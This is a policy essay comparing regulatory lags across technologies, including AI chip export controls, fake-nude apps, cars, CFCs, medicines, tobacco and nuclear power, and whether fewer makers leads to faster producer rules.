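Governments that cannot control copies of a model can try to control the chips developers need to train the next one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022, seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT made the technology famous, the United States restricted exports of the best AI chips to China. Rules on encryption producers also came before the product that made encryption famous.

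The early rules mostly controlled where the chips went and largely did not cover remote use. A Chinese developer could rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, and only data would cross China's border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, about four years after the first controls. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

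Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to export or transfer a covered chip if the seller or other party transferring it knows it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

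"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take 760 H100s three months at full theoretical speed, and real training runs are much slower. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly. Networked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites, though a developer might still rent from several unconnected operators.

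The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The framework never covered open weights.

Some evidence suggests that the chip controls constrain Chinese AI developers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article cites unnamed sources for Moonshot's forecast that this interval would grow to a year or more if the company lost overseas computing entirely. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is already late, but the rule was only a week old at the time, so it can hardly have caused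 much of the delay.

American companies had also begun to block distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The House chairmen say Chinese developers used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect these answers. OpenAI and Anthropic can shut down such accounts because their models are closed, so the companies themselves control a second choke point.

Smugglers have evaded the chip controls. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Houston businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The *Financial Times* estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China in three months of 2025. Washington has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 it set conditions for selling some advanced chips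 to China legally, including a cap at half the volume sold to American customers, according to the Federal Register.

China has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72 per cent for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet its best open-weight model is only three months behind. Export controls have apparently limited the number of chips China gets far more than the quality of its models, although the gap might have been smaller without them.

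### Apps that make fake nude images

Making a fake nude image doesn't require a frontier model or scarce chips. The first widely known app, DeepNude, appeared in June 2019 and turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude for $50. The developer withdrew it on 27 June, the day after the technology site Motherboard reported on it, writing that people were too likely to misuse it and that some copies would spread anyway. Copies did spread, and imitators followed. The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023.

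That autumn, boys in New Jersey and Texas made fake nudes of girls at their schools. Fourteen-year-old Elliston Berry's family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove hers, and succeeded after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz sponsored the Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2 and President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act made it a federal crime to publish such an image or threaten to. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

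The EU went further and banned the apps themselves. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | In force | Time since DeepNude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's law on faked sexual images | People who share them | July 2019 | Under a month |
| Take It Down Act, criminal provisions | People who publish them | May 2025 | 5 years 11 months |
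| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms | May 2026 | 6 years 11 months |
| EU ban | Makers and sellers of the apps | December 2026 | 7 years 5 months |

Virginia's legislators passed their law before DeepNude appeared, in response to earlier fake videos. The rules for users again came before the rule for producers, this time by more than seven years.

One large company was much easier to influence. In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Regulators in several countries opened inquiries or blocked Grok, and by mid-January X said it had stopped the chatbot from editing pictures of real people in this way. Reporters still found ways around the restriction. But X could change the product for everyone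 at once, while DeepNude's imitators were still in business more than six years after its developer withdrew the app.

Many of those imitators are hard even to identify. In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind one app, ClothOff. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands and, her lawyers believe, run from Belarus, so an EU fine is unlikely to deter its operators much.

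But the apps depend on larger companies. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 of these websites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery, and 54 let users sign in with a Google account. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in 2024, and within a year ten had closed or become unavailable in California. A court order to a hosting company can close a site even when nobody can find its owner, though the owner may move to another host. The TikTok law similarly worked through app stores and hosting companies.

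The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline leaves platforms little time to check a removal request and that the Act does little to deter false ones, so platforms will delete lawful pictures to be safe. Relying on intermediaries also misses some offenders, because someone who runs a downloaded image model at home needs no hosting company or app store, and a platform can act only if the picture is posted there.

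## The cases compared

The European Union banned apps that make fake nude images seven years after the first well-known one appeared, although many people make such apps and some of them hide. American carmakers faced no federal safety law until 71 years after the first sales, although three companies had most of the market by then. These two cases count against the idea that technologies with a few known makers are regulated sooner. The table below compares them with the other main cases.

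| Technology | Makers when the producer rule came | First sale | First known harm | First user rule | First producer rule | Trigger event | Did the makers want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitoxins | Few, plus public laboratories | 1892 | 1901 | – | 1902 | Antitoxin deaths, 1901 | Did not fight it |
| Ordinary medicines | Very many | Before 1800 | By 1879 | – | 1906 | Magazine exposés, 1905–06 | Mostly not |
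| Aircraft | Small firms, none dominant | 1909 | 1908 | 1911 | 1926 | *Shenandoah* crash, 1925 | Yes |
| Cars | Three with about 90% | 1895 | 1899 | 1901 | 1966 | GM's investigation of Nader, 1966 | No |
| Lead in petrol | Four | 1923 | 1924 | – | 1973 | None | No, but carmakers did |
| CFCs in aerosols | About six | About 1930 | 1974 | – | 1978 | None | No |
| CFCs in other uses | Five | About 1930 | 1974 | – | 1988 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Only from 1986 |
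| PFOS | One | 1956 | 1978 | – | 2002 | None | It had already agreed to stop |
| Encryption (exports) | Few | 1970s | – | – | 1950s | None | No |
| Social media | A few platforms | 2006 | 2006 | 2008 (Missouri) | 2017 (Germany) | Hate speech after 2015 | No |
| Consumer drones | One dominant | 2013 | 2015 | 2015 | 2021 | None | Drone businesses wanted rules |
| Frontier AI | A handful | 2020 | 2023 | – | 2024 (lapsed 2025) | None | Divided |
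| Fake-nude apps | Dozens, many hidden | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 | 2026 (EU) | Grok images, 2025–26 | No |

"Known harm" means a death, a worrying company test or a published warning, and a dash means there is no clear date. The date for a producer rule is the year a government adopted it, except for frontier AI and the EU's app ban, where it is the year the rule took effect. The 1926 aircraft law counts as a producer rule because it affected manufacturers in practice.

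### Lags from first sale and from first harm

| Technology | Makers | Years from first sale to producer rule | Years from first known harm to producer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitoxins | Few | 10 | 1 |
| Frontier AI | Few | 4 | 1 |
| CFCs in aerosols | Few | 48 | 4 |
| Consumer drones | Few | 8 | 6 |
| Fake-nude apps | Many | 7 | 7 |
| Social media | Few | 11 | 11 |
| CFCs in other uses | Few | 58 | 14 |
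| Aircraft | Many | 17 | 18 |
| PFOS | Few | 46 | 24 |
| Ordinary medicines | Many | Over 100 | At least 27 |
| Lead in petrol | Few | 50 | 49 |
| Cars | Few | 71 | 67 |
| Encryption (exports) | Few | About −20 | – |

Excluding encryption, the median lag from first sale to regulation is 46 years for the nine products with few makers and 17 years for the three with many. Counting from first known harm reverses the order, to 11 years for few makers and 18 for many. The main reason is that CFCs were on sale for more than forty years before anyone suspected them of causing harm, and PFOS for more than twenty.

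Counting from first harm is fairer to governments, but it makes the companies' secrecy look like government delay. If the count for lead and PFOS started when outsiders had strong evidence, the median for technologies with few makers would fall from 11 years to 6.

Neither comparison is strong statistical evidence. The many-makers group has only three products, so swapping one of them for another could reverse the result. The lags for products with few makers range from one year to 67, so knowing that an industry has few makers helps very little in predicting how long its rule will take.

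The timing of user rules is much more regular. Five of the technologies had a user rule, and it always came before the producer rule, by 65 years for cars, 15 for aircraft, nine for social media, seven for fake-nude apps and about five for drones. All five user rules came within six years of first sale. A legislature can write a speed limit without any information from manufacturers.

### Contrasts inside one industry

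Antitoxins and ordinary medicines are the best test, because the country and the decade were the same but the number of makers differed greatly. Congress licensed the few antitoxin makers within a year of the deaths, while the many makers of ordinary medicines held off a weaker law for 27 years. This comparison favours the idea that regulation comes sooner when there are few makers, although the antitoxin companies had less to defend.

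In other pairs the makers were the same but the lag differed, so the number of makers cannot explain the difference. The same half-dozen companies made CFCs for every use, but the aerosol ban came ten years before the wider limits, mainly because aerosols had cheap substitutes. Congress passed the TikTok law in 50 days but has been considering the Kids Online Safety Act for nearly five years. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in three days, while Congress still has not passed a law on frontier models.

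The number of makers helps explain how well officials did once they had a rule or a threat to use. They did better with Netscape than with PGP, and better with Grok than with DeepNude's imitators. With Netscape and Grok, officials could find the maker, and the maker could change or withhold the product.

### Disasters, agencies and evidence

Stalled laws tend to pass soon after a trigger event. The 1906, 1938 and 1962 drug laws, the 1926 aviation law and the 1966 car safety law each passed within a year after one. But the rules on petrol lead, aerosol CFCs and PFOS followed no such event, and the 1924 deaths of workers making leaded petrol led to no federal law. Airliners were already under federal rules at the time of the Grand Canyon collision and the first 737 MAX crash, and Congress took more than two years to legislate after each.

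An agency that already has the power to act can be much quicker. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in the so-called flash crash, and people blamed high-speed trading by computer. Hundreds of firms traded this way, but on a few exchanges, which the Securities and Exchange Commission already regulated. On 10 June the Commission approved rules that halted trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. The European Union put its main rules on computerised trading into a new law, which took effect in January 2018.

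Agencies with power can also be slow. NHTSA had authority over car design throughout the long fight over airbags, and the EPA took fifteen years after listing two PFAS to limit them in drinking water. Even so, it makes sense to look for existing powers first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing California's stricter AI bill, suggests collecting reports of harm and checking whether existing regulators can deal with them before creating new powers.

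Governments may also react faster to an invention that resembles something they already regulate, because the laws and officials are in place. An invention that seems entirely new may get no response for years or decades. Drones fit this pattern well, because the FAA could treat them as small aircraft. Connecticut treated cars as fast carriages and had rules for them within six years. But the comparison with carriages may have slowed the producer rule, because it suggested that drivers were the problem and gave no guidance on steering columns.

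Kołacz and Quintavalla (2018), in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, reach a related conclusion from the history of money, windmills and data storage. They argue that law follows changes in how people live rather than the pace of invention. For example, Europe had the printing press by about 1439, but England's first copyright statute came in 1710. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because they don't measure social change separately, and almost any late law can be explained by slow social change.

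Disputed evidence explains a good deal of the delay in chemicals. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, new ways of doing harm slow governments more than new products do. The danger of a plane crash is obvious without research. With smog or the build-up of pesticides in animals, scientists first had to establish how the harm happened, and companies could mix their own interests with honest scientific doubt.

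The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898. It reports that British factory inspectors looked into asbestos in 1912 and 1917 and both times found too little evidence to do more. Britain's first asbestos regulations came in 1931. Full information about the pesticide DDT came two decades after its wide use began. *Science as a Guide in Regulating Technology* attributes this partly to research funding, which favoured immediate problems over long-term basic work. Aerosol CFCs, which had cheap substitutes, do not fit this explanation well, because they were banned quickly even though the kind of harm was entirely new.

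Industry demand for regulation is the weakest of these explanations. Aircraft makers asked for a law and waited five years. After DuPont accepted limits on CFCs in 1986, governments agreed on a treaty within a year, but they were also worried about the hole in the ozone layer.

### Old products, new products and rival industries

In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983), the lawyer Peter Huber argued that Congress chooses between standard setting and screening based on whether it sees a risk as old or new. Under standard setting, companies carry on until an agency has enough evidence to make them change. Under screening, which includes premarket approval, a company must first prove its product acceptable. Congress chose standards for cars and coal power, and screening for aircraft and nuclear plants.

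Whether a regulator sets standards or approves products before sale affects the lag because it changes who loses from delay. A carmaker saves money each year that a proposed standard is delayed, while a drug company loses sales each year that it waits for approval. Having few makers should therefore lengthen the lag mainly under standard setting, where a small group can pay lawyers to stall. In 1983, cars and airliners both had few American makers. By then NHTSA had spent 14 years trying to require automatic restraints, while no new airliner could carry passengers until the FAA had certified it.

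Huber thought screening did more harm than Congress realised. If tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and its maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker will never apply, even if the pesticide is safe. This favours products with large markets, and so probably large firms. Huber explains the double standard by arguing that taking away a familiar product angers its makers and users, whereas people who would have benefited from a new one never find out what they missed. That is convincing for new versions of products the government already worries about, such as the next drug or airliner, but it doesn't explain why Congress didn't screen cars in 1895 or social media in 2006, when they were new.

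*Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) looks instead at the firms whose older product a new technology threatens. In the model, these firms pay legislators to regulate the new technology heavily. This works only if the new technology is not hugely better than the old one and legislators are easy to influence. High fixed costs in the old industry leave it with fewer producers and larger profits, so it can afford to pay more.

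In a study of 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries, new technologies with a close older rival spread more slowly where courts were weak or the government was undemocratic or military. The effect was smaller for technologies with no such rival. In China, boat owners and officials with an interest in river transport obstructed the railways, partly by refusing permits. By the end of the nineteenth century, China had 829 kilometres of track and Spain had about 13 times as much. In Japan, domestic telephone makers obtained limits on foreign investment under the military government of 1932–45. Japan had just caught up with France in telephones per person, but it fell behind again and stayed behind until 1960.

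Their data measure how fast technologies spread, not when rules arrived, and they infer lobbying from the type of government instead of observing it. China's railways also faced opposition from people who feared foreign control. Still, the results fit the history of American trucking, where railways obtained early limits on their competitors. Counting only the makers of a new technology leaves out these older firms.

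Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, followed American companies from 1999 to 2017 and found that the average merger came with a rise in lobbying spending of $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 per cent. The increase was larger when the merging firms were in the same industry. Companies were also more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team after a merger.

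Their explanation adds to Olson's because it implies that ten firms would have less reason than one to fight a safety rule, even if they cooperated perfectly in opposing it. Suppose customers would pay up to $13 for a product that costs $1 to make, the price falls by $1 for every million units sold, and the rule adds $3 to the cost of each unit. In a standard model like theirs, a single producer loses $15.75 million in profit, two competing producers lose $7 million each, and ten lose about half a million each. Together the ten lose only $5.2 million, because competition had already left them with little profit.

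The merger study does not show that the extra lobbying delayed any safety rule. Cowgill and colleagues also note that McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) found no strong link between economic concentration and lobbying concentration when they compared whole industries. Concentration can even prompt regulation, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists it among the causes of early federal regulation, which began with the Interstate Commerce Commission for railways in 1887. The Commission was created more than fifty years after the first American railways opened, and the main complaint was about prices.

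### Tobacco, steamboats and nuclear power

Cigarettes had few makers, but regulation came very late. Six companies made nearly all American cigarettes in 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their British study linking smoking to lung cancer. The Surgeon General's report followed fourteen years later, and the industry kept fighting for another 34 years, according to Third Bit's *Regulation Works* (2026). Congress required a warning on packets in 1965, 15 years after the study, but the same law stopped states from requiring different ones. The FDA gained power over cigarettes only in 2009, 59 years after the study, with the support of Philip Morris, the market leader. About fifteen states had banned cigarette sales around the turn of the century, partly on moral grounds, but the last of them repealed its ban in 1927.

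Steamboat boilers had many makers, mostly small workshops, and their failures were easy to see. Steamboat and train disasters killed tens and often hundreds of people at a time, according to Kuenker's dissertation. Commercial steamboat service began in 1807, and explosions were killing passengers by 1816. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838, months after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, and a stronger one in 1852, which required boiler tests and licensed engineers. These laws came 22 and 36 years after the first deadly explosions. Repeated disasters did not bring quick rules when Congress had no agency to turn to and many members doubted its power to act. Enforcement was easier than the number of makers would suggest, because steamboats had to stop at known ports. By 1855 the Treasury had put a boiler safety device on hundreds of steamboats, according to Bernhardt (2008), though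 it apparently did not work well.

Congress regulated nuclear power before the industry had any customers. It made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946 and let private companies build reactors under licence from 1954, three years before the first full-scale American power station opened. A few firms built the reactors, but the technology's origin in the atomic bomb better explains the early rules. Encryption, which also came out of military work, has a negative lag too. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the industry as well as regulate it, until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Morone and Woodhouse report that many people came to see the Commission's decisions as badly flawed for lack of outside scrutiny. They also point out that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave nearby residents, on average, less than 1 per cent of a year's natural radiation. *Social Control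 of Technological Risks* attributes the industry's safety record partly to the small number of plants, run by competent organisations, which makes them easier to watch. That argument depends on the number of operators and sites, not the number of manufacturers.

### Problems with the sample

Nearly all these technologies ended up with a producer rule, which is partly why historians wrote about them. The comparison leaves out products that worried people for a while but never got a rule, and nobody knows whether those tended to have few makers. It also leaves out warnings that turned out to be wrong. That may matter less than it seems, because the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged only four to be actual false alarms. But critics had already complained about those 88 cases, so they are a selected sample too.

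Regulation of recent technologies also looks faster than it is. A drone that went on sale in 2013 cannot yet have a lag of more than 13 years, while a car sold in 1895 could have a lag of 71. Social media has a lag of 11 years in the table because Germany acted in 2017. The American lag is already 20 years and growing, since Congress has not passed a comparable law.

Even so, governments may have become faster at regulating. *Accountability in AI* (2021) estimates that AI went from widespread talk of principles to proposed EU regulation about twice as fast as data protection had. Much of the paper concerns accreditation, and it suggests that speed may be a disadvantage, because early rules may be bad. If regulation did speed up in general, that would shorten the lags for drones, social media and AI, which all happen to have few makers.

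The cases are also not independent. Most are American, so they share the same Congress, courts and Constitution. The dates are debatable too. If the lag for cars were counted from the 1930s, when doctors complained about dashboards, it would be about thirty years instead of 67. For frontier AI, the lag from the first warning would be two years instead of one if it were counted to California's law of September 2025 rather than to the federal reporting rule that lapsed. The number of makers is also a judgement, especially for social media and for aircraft in 1926.
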